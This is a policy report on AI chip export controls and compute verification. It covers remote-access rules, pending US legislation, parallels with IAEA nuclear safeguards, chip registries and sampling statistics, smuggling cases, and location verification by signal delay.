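Export law covers goods, software and technology, and a company that rents out a chip hands over none of these. For this reason, BIS once advised that its regulations did not cover computing services, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such services, but Congress has not passed it. The new rule covers rentals mainly by regulating what happens to the chips. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports all of the rule.

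BIS also claims that some earlier rentals were already illegal. Since 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or with a Chinese parent. BIS now says this phrase always covered data centers where such a company remotely used more than half the computing power, and it has urged violators to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable.

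The earlier documents give the critics some support. The older BIS regulation gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad, which would hold the chips itself. On May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance repeating that Chinese-owned companies abroad needed licenses, but it told genuine data center operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using their chips. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) described the license requirement as applying to companies "receiving the items", and a tenant does not receive the chips. An operator that relied on this reading could have a reasonable defense, at least for rentals before November.

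### The AI Overwatch and Match Acts

Congress may soon write some of these restrictions into law. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The White House added provisions to the bill that cover Chinese use of chips in overseas data centers, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Those provisions could give remote-access controls the statutory basis that critics say they lack.

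Under the Match Act, American officials would negotiate with allied governments before the administration imposed controls on foreign makers of chipmaking tools, such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. An earlier version would have banned these companies from servicing restricted machines already in China. The current version would instead require American permission, so the government could decide how much servicing to allow.

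Congress is considering both acts as part of the annual defense bill, along with a third on tracking chips. The House passed its version by 219 to 206 on July 22, 2026, eight days after a Senate vote to begin debate failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. By November the Senate's version contained all three acts. On December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to put them in the final text, according to Eastland's sources.

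As of December 4, neither act was law. Both look likely to pass because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but in November the administration had not endorsed them. Congress dropped a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the 2025 defense bill after Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House backing.

### Does denial slow China down?

The best evidence that export controls still deny China something important comes from the hardware it cannot replace. Foreign restrictions cover memory and lithography, the two main limits on Huawei's small output. Chinese companies also go to considerable trouble to rent or smuggle American chips, which they would have little reason to do if domestic ones were good enough.

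China's falling share of the world's computing power is weaker evidence. American companies have increased their spending so much that China's share would probably have fallen somewhat even with open trade. The short lag of the leading Chinese models also shows that less hardware doesn't translate directly into worse models.

Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 is 60% as large as its figure for all other Chinese-owned computing power. Chinese developers also rent computing power, a practice that grew where the export controls had left the law unclear. Since both smuggling and rentals depend on American chips, stopping them could still reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers. The November rule will test this unusually directly, because so much of the capacity that Chinese tenants are known to use abroad is in Johor.

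It is harder to tell whether export controls speed up China's development of substitutes. Huawei is on course to nearly double its chip output in 2026, and restrictions on Nvidia leave Huawei with customers who might otherwise buy elsewhere. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that American companies need to compete in the Chinese market. But China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the American controls on AI chips, so it would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. The controls probably made that effort more urgent and guaranteed more demand for Chinese chips, while making chipmaking machines and memory harder to get.

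Selling H200s would add to China's computing power within months, whereas any delay to Huawei would take several years to appear and would depend on Chinese customers continuing to prefer Nvidia. China could also buy the chips and subsidize Huawei at the same time. On the current evidence, restricting finished chips slows China's growth in computing power but somewhat speeds its shift to domestic chips, and the restrictions on tools and memory do the most to limit that shift.

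The United States has also tried to limit Huawei's market abroad. In May 2025 it presumed that the production of certain Ascend chips had violated its export rules, so anyone who used, sold or financed them, in any country, risked violating the rules too. This may discourage a government in Southeast Asia from buying Ascends. It does little to deter buyers inside China, where Huawei's customers already expect American sanctions.

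### Denial as hardware spreads

While hardware remains concentrated, the United States and a few allies can keep nearly everyone else from building frontier AI. A newcomer needs chips from Nvidia, AMD or Google, and export controls can block it before it has acquired any. For this to work, the supplier countries have to agree. If the Netherlands or South Korea kept selling what the United States withheld, American companies would lose business and the buyer would be delayed only slightly.

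Once allied states own large clusters, a supplier's leverage depends mostly on future shipments. The November rule uses that leverage to restrict installed chips too, since an operator that rents them to a prohibited customer may be unable to buy more. This works as long as the operator wants to expand and has no other supplier. The restriction is designed to keep Chinese companies out, and does not stop a friendly government from training a dangerous model on its own chips.

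Export controls can only slow the growth of computing capacity in a rival state with its own chip industry, and restrictions on memory, lithography machines and maintenance become more important than those on finished chips. Epoch AI's projections for Huawei suggest that the memory shortage alone could keep China from matching the largest American sites for several years. But China already has enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so any limit on runs of that size needs its consent.

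## What can nuclear safeguards teach about inspecting data centers?

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already do much of the work with uranium and plutonium that a verifier would have to do with AI chips. With the host state's consent, they visit sites they do not own and check that nobody has diverted civilian material to weapons. They applied these checks, called safeguards, in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

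### How the IAEA checks a state

Of those states, 182 have comprehensive safeguards agreements, which follow a model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972). The state first declares all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, then reports any change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. It also gives the IAEA design information on each facility, including its capacity, its layout, the route material takes through it and how staff track that material. For a new facility, the state has to supply this information before any nuclear material arrives.

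Inspectors then check the declaration by comparing the state's reports with the plant's records, taking their own measurements and working out how much material is unaccounted for. They can also seal containers and install cameras to show whether anyone has opened or moved something since the last visit.

The IAEA carries out ad hoc inspections to check a state's first declaration, and routine inspections after that. If it finds the state's explanations inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, which may extend to places that routine inspectors can't enter. The state may reject individual inspectors, but repeated refusals go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of member states.

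The model agreement also protects secrets. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and inspectors can read a sensitive design at the plant instead of taking a copy. A state can ask for a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive process step, so that inspectors can measure what enters and leaves without studying the step itself.

Some nuclear material is not inspected. A state may withdraw uranium for a military use that the treaty permits, such as submarine propulsion, and it doesn't have to reveal classified details. The recognized nuclear-weapon states have much looser agreements, under which the IAEA chooses which facilities to inspect from a list the state provides. The strictest safeguards therefore apply to states that renounced nuclear weapons. But an AI agreement between the United States and China would have to work for the two states with the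 most hardware.

### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA can't check everything all the time, so it sets its inspection effort using two numbers.

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material with which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

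The other is the detection time, which is how long inspectors have to notice a diversion. It depends on how long the state would need to turn the diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA deliberately keeps these estimates cautious by assuming that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and by leaving out transport time.

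Detection time should roughly match this conversion time, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Plutonium metal therefore needs far more frequent checks than fresh fuel for a power station. Detection time can be longer in a state where the IAEA has found no sign of secret activities.

### Iraq and the sites nobody declared

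Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon even though it had accepted comprehensive safeguards. Inspectors uncovered the program in 1991, after the Gulf War. They had been checking the sites that Iraq declared, while much of the work went on elsewhere.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the safeguards system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, in Iraq and elsewhere, although every state involved either abandoned its program or was found out before it had a weapon. The IAEA already had the right to safeguard all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not, and could ask for special inspections. But its routine work concentrated on declared facilities, and demanding access anywhere else was politically difficult.

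In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each state can choose to sign. It requires an expanded declaration covering all parts of the state's nuclear industry and gives inspectors broader rights of access. This lets inspectors look for inconsistencies across the whole country, for instance between the fuel a state makes and the reactors it says it has. They also follow up tips from national intelligence agencies, which have the satellites and spies that the IAEA lacks.

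By 2024, 137 states had an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of them remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could reach that conclusion only about the material they had declared.

Baker reports no known major failure of comprehensive safeguards combined with an Additional Protocol. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because he counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest systems, and any undetected attempts are missing from that count.

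For AI, Iraq is a warning against an agreement that covers only the large data centers everyone already knows about.

### Iran and the locked door

Iran shows what happens when a state stops cooperating. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the United States joined in, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. The Iranian outlet Tabnak, which published a Persian text of the IAEA's latest report, says that Iran's president signed a law in July suspending cooperation, that Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September on procedures for resuming inspections, and that Iran declared the agreement void in November.

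Some inspections resumed for a while, and in November 2025 the IAEA's director general said that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. But on November 13, 2026, the IAEA reported that inspectors had no access to facilities other than the Bushehr power plant, which they had visited in September, and that it could not rule out a diversion of declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

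The last estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, from June 13, 2025, was 440.9 kilograms, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA's tables put the conversion time for such material at days or weeks unless it is in used reactor fuel, but inspectors had not verified the stockpile for 17 months.

Iran's legal duty to give inspectors access never lapsed. The IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026. In October, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). But *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Western governments were still asking for access to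 those sites on November 19.

A state could shut inspectors out of its data centers in the same way. The other parties would know at once that they had lost access, which is a useful warning, but they would not know whether anyone was cheating. They would need to have agreed beforehand on how to respond, because the inspectors can't force their way in.

The attacks may also make states less willing to declare sites, because Iran had declared some of the damaged facilities. A government might fear that an attacker would use a list of its data centers to choose targets. As a precedent for disclosure, Baker cites the United States and the Soviet Union, which told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But each could retaliate if attacked, unlike a smaller state with a sovereign cluster.

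### Inspecting a data center

Most parts of the nuclear system have a plausible counterpart in a data center.

| Nuclear safeguards | Possible data center equivalent |
|---|---|
| Declaration of all nuclear material | Number, type, owner and location of all AI chips |
| Design information before material arrives | Floor plan, power supply, cooling and network layout before chips arrive |
| Independent measurement | Counting chips, reading serial numbers and testing a sample for speed |
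| Seals and cameras | Seals on racks and spare chips; cameras on server halls and loading docks |
| Routine inspection | Unannounced checks of randomly chosen chips |
| Special inspection | A visit to a building that the state has not declared |
| Protected designs and processes | Model weights, code, training data and customers' files |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) makes the most detailed case for inspecting data centers soon. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. They found that most verification methods need years of research, but concluded that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology.

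A chip could be built to report its own location, for example by exchanging timed signals with servers around the world. A state could defeat this by extracting the secret key that identifies the chip and using another device to answer in the chip's place. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that chips secure enough to prevent this were at least two years away.

Inspectors can answer the same question without any new chip. The state reports its data centers, inspectors identify and count the chips, and the results go into a central registry. Inspectors later return to check that a random sample of the chips is still there, while cameras and perimeter controls cover the time between visits. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account published in 2026, compares this approach with inspections under the START nuclear treaty and says it could begin almost immediately.

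Inspectors with access to a data center could also limit what its chips can do. In a large training run, groups of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a model answering users' questions sends out only short pieces of text. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but restrict the group's connection to everything outside it. The group could still serve users, but it couldn't take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and monitor the equipment but would not have to see any code.

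These conclusions come from published research and conversations with experts, and a trial at a working data center could reveal difficulties that they missed. Access is also politically sensitive, because a foreign team walking through a server hall might plant a device or notice something valuable. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as location and computing capacity can expose other strategic information. Chips that could prove their own location would avoid some of these problems, so Scher and Thiergart recommend pursuing both inspections and such chips.

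### Confirming a warhead without learning its design

Secrecy has been an even harder problem for nuclear inspectors, because a state will not show a rival the design of its warheads. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors measured the neutrons coming from closed Soviet missile canisters. They could tell from the pattern whether a canister held a permitted missile with one warhead or a banned one with three.

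Inspectors could measure an object's radiation to confirm that it is a real warhead, but a detailed measurement would reveal too much about the design. One solution is an information barrier, a sealed device that inspectors and hosts agree on. It measures the object, compares the result with agreed features, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and displays only a green or red light. Both sides must be sure that the device contains no hidden functions.

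Physicists have also developed a way to check a warhead without ever recording its secret design. The host secretly loads each detector with enough counts beforehand that a genuine warhead would bring its total to 1,000. If 600 neutrons would pass through a genuine warhead and reach a certain detector, for example, the host loads that detector with 400 counts. When the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees the same total on every detector and learns nothing about the design, whereas a fake would produce different totals.

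The host could try to load the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which set of loaded detectors to use on the suspect object and which to use on a warhead known to be genuine, such as one taken from a deployed missile. No arms control treaty has yet used this method.

The same idea could help in a data center, where a trusted machine might examine a training record and report only whether it matches the declaration. Some recent chips support a limited form of this, called confidential computing, which lets two parties run code they have both reviewed and learn only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that confidential computing would withstand every attack a state could mount. Training runs are also harder to check than warheads, because each one is different and inspectors have no genuine example for comparison.

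### Breakout time for a training run

For an agreement on AI, the counterpart of conversion time is breakout time, the time a party would need to finish a prohibited training run after starting to cheat.

Suppose a state moves 100,000 H100s from its declared data centers to a hidden site the day after an annual inspection. Following the IAEA's cautious practice, assume that the site already has power, cooling and working software, and ignore the time for transport. At 40% utilization, the chips do 4 x 10^19 useful FLOP/s and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Inspectors would not find the empty racks until the next annual inspection, about eleven months after the run ended. Even an honest report could come too late under the nuclear timetable, which gives a state until the end of April to report a removal made on March 1.

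The run takes about 2.9 million H100-days however many chips share the work, so the significant quantity of chips depends on how often inspectors check, unlike the fixed 25 kilograms for uranium-235.

| Time between checks | H100-equivalents that could finish the run in between |
|---|---|
| One year | 7,900 |
| 90 days | 32,000 |
| 30 days | 96,000 |
| 7 days | 413,000 |

With yearly checks, inspectors would have to detect the loss of 7,900 chips, about 0.7% of the roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Random sampling would make this easier. If 0.7% of the chips were missing, a random sample of a little over 400 from the full list would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip.

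But one absent chip proves little, since chips fail and operators replace them. Inspectors would also have to reach the selected chips before anyone could move substitutes into place. The IAEA is familiar with this tactic from nuclear plants, where an operator may borrow material from another facility during an inspection or replace real fuel with dummy fuel.

Checking every month would raise the quantity that inspectors need to detect to nearly 100,000 chips, which would be much harder to move unnoticed. Cameras that send pictures to the inspectors could further shorten the interval between checks. For chips, continuous monitoring is therefore more important than visits alone.

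None of this helps if the state breaks the agreement at a declared site. Colossus 2, with nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, could in theory complete the run in about two and a half days, and inspectors who arrived afterward would still find every chip in its place.

### Where the comparison breaks down

That last case shows the most serious weakness in the comparison. Inspectors who know that plutonium is still in its sealed container know that it is not in a bomb, which is the main thing they need to establish. But someone can use a chip to break the rules without moving it from its rack, so counting and photographing chips establishes only that nobody is using them somewhere else.

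Nuclear inspectors do face a similar problem with reactors. An operator can secretly put uranium into a declared reactor, where neutrons turn some of it into plutonium. But this produces physical material that somebody has to handle, and inspectors can collect samples from the surroundings. A training run produces only a file, which sampling the server hall can't detect once the operator has moved it elsewhere. Data center inspectors would have to rely on records made during the run, former employees who talk, or controls over the data leaving the building.

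Late discovery is also less useful for AI models than for nuclear material. A state can still hand over a secret store of plutonium after inspectors find it, but nobody can be sure of finding every copy of a finished model.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that no comparable measurement can detect a harmful AI system in advance. This is a strong objection to an agreement that bans dangerous models, but a weaker one to a limit on hardware or the size of training runs, since chips and electricity can be measured.

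The many ordinary uses of AI chips are a weaker objection to inspections than they first appear, because nuclear technology has the same problem and the IAEA built its inspections around it. The 1965 safeguards document, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), starts from the fact that peaceful nuclear technology is closely tied to making material for weapons. Still, AI chips serve far more customers for far more purposes, so inspectors would disrupt more legitimate work and have more kinds of activity to tell apart.

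Private ownership is a practical obstacle because safeguards agreements bind states. An American government that signed one would need the legal power to make Google or Microsoft admit foreign inspectors. A cloud company would also have to protect its customers, who come from many other countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites the inspections of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent from another industry with both civilian and military uses. It also argues that the AI supply chain is easier to oversee than the nuclear one. Each type of controlled equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

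Belfield's argument is strongest for new chips, because a handful of factories can report what they make. Those reports would be less help in locating the millions of chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart concede that lost chips would be hard to find, because they have no distinctive physical signature and look like any other computer equipment from a distance.

Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed to train a given model, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little. If the chip requirement halved every year, a model that took 100,000 chips 29 days to train would need only 12,500 chips for the same period three years later. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart consider this a core difficulty, along with training methods that spread one run over several locations. They warn that a determined state might combine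 sites with as few as 5,000 chips each. Belfield accepts that major advances in algorithms or distributed training would make his proposals much less compelling.

Baker, who later led the work on declared and undeclared compute, gives the most careful defense of the comparison. He argues that, with enough preparation, the main obstacles to inspecting data centers would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. That preparation includes developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without revealing secrets. He estimates that inspecting data centers used for large-scale AI development would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less. But states may be less willing to bear that cost than they were for nuclear weapons, because they have so far given AI security a lower priority.

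Baker also recommends starting with a limited system whose powers can grow. All the strongest nuclear systems developed this way. Safeguards against the spread of weapons covered only research reactors at first, and later all of a state's nuclear facilities. The superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of the more important long-range ones. Over time, inspectors gained experience, and governments learned that they could admit inspectors without losing their secrets.

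This approach takes time, and Iraq shows the danger of relying on early safeguards. Comprehensive safeguards were about two decades old when inspectors discovered the Iraqi program, and the Additional Protocol came six years later. An agreement on AI would have to close its gaps much faster if the number of chips needed for a dangerous model kept falling.

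## How could every AI chip be accounted for?

Accounting for every AI chip would require a register that records each chip when it leaves the factory and tracks every change of owner until the chip is scrapped. Without such a record, an inspector who counts 29,000 chips in a server hall can't tell whether that is how many should be there. Nobody keeps a register of all the world's AI chips, but companies and customs offices already hold much of the information it would need.

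### From wafer to scrap

Consider an Nvidia B200 on its way to a data center in Malaysia.

| Step | What the record contains | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer | Customer, design, number of working processors | Foundry |
| Packaging | Processors and memory received, finished chips sent out | Packaging company |
| Server assembly | Serial numbers, buyer | Server maker |
| Shipment | Type of goods, value, declared destination | Exporter and customs offices |
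| Installation | Inventory of chips or servers | Data center operator, sometimes Nvidia |
| Resale | Invoice | Seller and buyer |
| Scrapping | Write-off in the accounts | Last owner |

The foundry knows how many chips it made, but the customer named in its records may not be the real buyer. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

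Packaging allows a second count. Each model of chip takes a fixed number of memory stacks, so a verifier could compare the memory makers' deliveries with the number of chips the packaging company reports.

Many of the known losses happen after server assembly. Typically, a shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

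Customs offices should have a record each time a server legally crosses a border, but the customs codes for AI servers don't distinguish them from cheap laptops, according to Tom's Hardware. Comparing two countries' records of the same trade reveals more. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, although differences in how the two countries classify goods could explain some of the gap. The United States had already asked Malaysia to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reported.

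After chips are installed, the best record of them is the operator's own inventory. Nvidia inspects some sites. One broker told reporters that a $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit. Such a threshold gives smugglers a reason to split their orders.

The only records of resales are private invoices. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors offering restricted chips in China, where selling them is legal. Scrapping probably has the weakest records, because an owner can write off a working chip as broken. A verifier could prevent this by requiring owners to hand over any chips they report as broken.

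*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and six would track production. The companies involved would have to share information they normally keep from competitors. NIST, the US standards institute, has found that the microelectronics industry still needs a way to pass on data about a part's origin while keeping it confidential.

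### The balance equation

With these records, a verifier can draw up an account for any site over any period:

**opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = chips unaccounted for**

Suppose a data center starts the year with 20,000 chips, receives 12,000 and ships out 2,000. It should have 30,000 at the end of the year, but inspectors count 29,850:

20,000 + 12,000 − 2,000 − 29,850 = 150

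The missing 150 chips are 0.5% of the expected stock. Some may be away for repair, or a clerk may have entered a delivery twice. Nuclear inspectors have to allow for measurement error when they weigh uranium powder, but chips can be counted exactly and have serial numbers, so the verifier can ask what happened to each of the 150.

An operator could hide the theft of 150 chips by claiming to have shipped them to a warehouse in Indonesia. Its own account would balance, but a registry would expose the lie because the warehouse would have no matching receipt. When a verifier adds up the accounts of all sites, genuine transfers cancel out, since one site's shipment is another's receipt. The total is then the number of chips unaccounted for, which is all chips ever made minus those scrapped and those counted at any site.

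A world total is too coarse to account for every chip unless it is compiled from individual serial numbers. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its ownership figures, which had counted some of Oracle's chips twice and inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That is enough computing power for 34 of the example runs of 10^26 FLOP.

### Super Micro and Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how the equation works with incomplete records. According to Bloomberg's reporting, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia cataloged Megaspeed's equipment, it found servers with about 86,000. With an opening stock of zero and no known shipments, the account is:

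0 + 136,000 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000

Epoch AI estimates that the missing chips equal about 111,000 H100s, almost enough for four example runs. The gap in the records doesn't show where the chips went. Some could have been in storage or lawfully resold, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, reports that Megaspeed has a complicated ownership structure that may have ties to China. US authorities have opened a criminal investigation into suspected smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export laws and will cooperate, according to Infobae.

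In March 2026, prosecutors unsealed charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two associates, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors allege that the three sent servers through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where workers repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. According to Converge Digest, the indictment covers about $2.5 billion of purchases in 2024 and 2025, and about $510 million of those servers allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

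The alleged method would have defeated a simple inventory check. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis report that the defendants are accused of using hair dryers to remove labels and serial numbers from the real servers and attaching them to dummies. In written testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen cited a 2024 investigation by The Information that described a similar method, in which smugglers who learned of an inspection copied serial numbers onto other servers.

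The allegations are unproven. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). Prosecutors did not charge the company, which told The Stack that the alleged conduct violated its policies.

Both cases suggest that comparing different kinds of records helps. Prosecutors say that the company buying the Super Micro servers had no room to store or use so many, which a verifier could have noticed by comparing its orders with the size and power supply of its data centers. US officials put shipments to this buyer on hold long before the indictment became public. Inspectors also need to switch servers on and test the chips, because a label on the box doesn't prove which chips are inside.

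Much of the public evidence on smuggling depends on the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. They account for almost nine-tenths of the reported diversions counted by Epoch AI, which total the equivalent of about 282,000 H100s. A much smaller case, involving 1,776 H100s and a company called Hao Global, is supported by a plea deal.

To estimate the total smuggled, Epoch AI has to guess how much smuggling goes unnoticed. It assumes that investigators and journalists detect between 10% and 80%, so the same known cases could imply totals that differ eightfold. It also separately estimates the total from the number of Chinese dealers and how much each sells. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and combining them gives 660,000.

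The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Epoch AI later produced a similar figure for that year, but it took part of its method from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Inspectors can't test every chip by hand, but a random sample can tell them a lot. Suppose a fraction *f* of the chips on the list is missing. One random check finds a chip in its place with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* checks all do so with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one chip missing is therefore:

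**1 − (1 − *f*)^*n***

To detect a loss with 95% confidence, inspectors need to check about 3/*f* randomly chosen chips, where *f* is the fraction missing. That means about 300 checks for a 1% loss and about 3,000 for a 0.1% loss. The size of the stock hardly matters. If a complete registry had listed the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 29,000 of them had gone missing, about 2,100 random checks would probably have revealed the loss.

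In practice, thieves take whole servers of eight chips each, but the formula assumes they take chips one at a time. If 1% of servers are missing, an inspector who tests all eight chips in each of 38 servers makes 304 checks but has only a 32% chance of noticing. The 300 checks therefore need to be spread across 300 different servers.

The figure of 300 checks also assumes that inspectors always recognize a fake chip. If they miss nine fakes in ten, 300 checks have only a 26% chance of detecting a 1% loss, and inspectors need about 3,000 to raise that chance back to 95%. A more reliable test for each chip can therefore save inspectors a lot of travel.

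Chips that are absent for innocent reasons make a theft harder to recognize. If 1% are normally away for repair, inspectors who make 300 checks should expect to find three missing. If thieves have taken another 1%, the inspectors should expect to find six missing, but they would find six or more about one time in twelve even without a theft. With 3,000 checks, they should expect 30 missing without a theft and 60 with one, which is a clear difference. They could also check each absence with the repair company.

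### Locating a chip by signal delay

Modern AI chips can identify themselves by signing a message with a secret key stored in the chip. A verifier can use these signatures to help check where a chip is. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond through optical fiber, so if the whole exchange takes one millisecond, the signal can have traveled at most 100 km each way. The cautious limit is 150 km, because a cheater might instead use a radio or laser link through the air, where signals travel almost 300 km per millisecond.

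The chip is often much closer than this limit, since cables take indirect routes and equipment along the way adds delay. But a cheater can only make the reply slower, which makes the chip appear farther away. For example, a landmark in Singapore could check a data center across the water in Johor. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. A reply within five milliseconds would place the chip within 750 km and rule out China.

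A slow reply, or no reply, proves much less than a fast one. The network may be congested, or the chip may be in a box or in a data center that its owner keeps off the internet. Near a border, the area where the chip could be may include both countries. The method also would not reveal that a Chinese company was renting chips in Johor.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, found in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that the method is less precise than GPS but harder to fake. IAPS estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It added that this version would work better with a central chip registry, which the verifier could use to look up which chips should respond.

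The method still depends on keeping the secret key inside the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, instead propose identifying a chip by small physical differences in its hardware. Their prototype recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another method, in which neighboring systems regularly exchange signals. These signals show that the systems are still together but not where they are, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection.

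Signals are also little help while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggests using signals as a first check, then sending inspectors or asking for a live video tour when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake. She also suggests accredited private auditors could do some of the work, because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology.

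### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check for advanced American chips abroad. The check could be a site inspection, a sworn statement from a company, or a signal from the chip. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

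A House committee passed the bill in March 2026. As of December 4, it was awaiting passage as part of the annual defense bill, along with the AI Overwatch and Match Acts. That version would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or "inventory monitoring", according to Eastland.

The three options differ greatly in strength. A sworn statement helps prosecutors after a lie is discovered, but it does little to expose one. Inspections can reveal dummies if inspectors test the hardware. MIT Technology Review, as summarized by Infobae, considers signals the hardest to evade. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that signals may also be the cheapest option.

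The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially unfeasible. But Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could comply. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

Existing systems also make it hard to argue that tracking chips is infeasible. Alphabet already tracks its own TPUs with similar technology, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that monitors a customer's chips and can show which country they are in.

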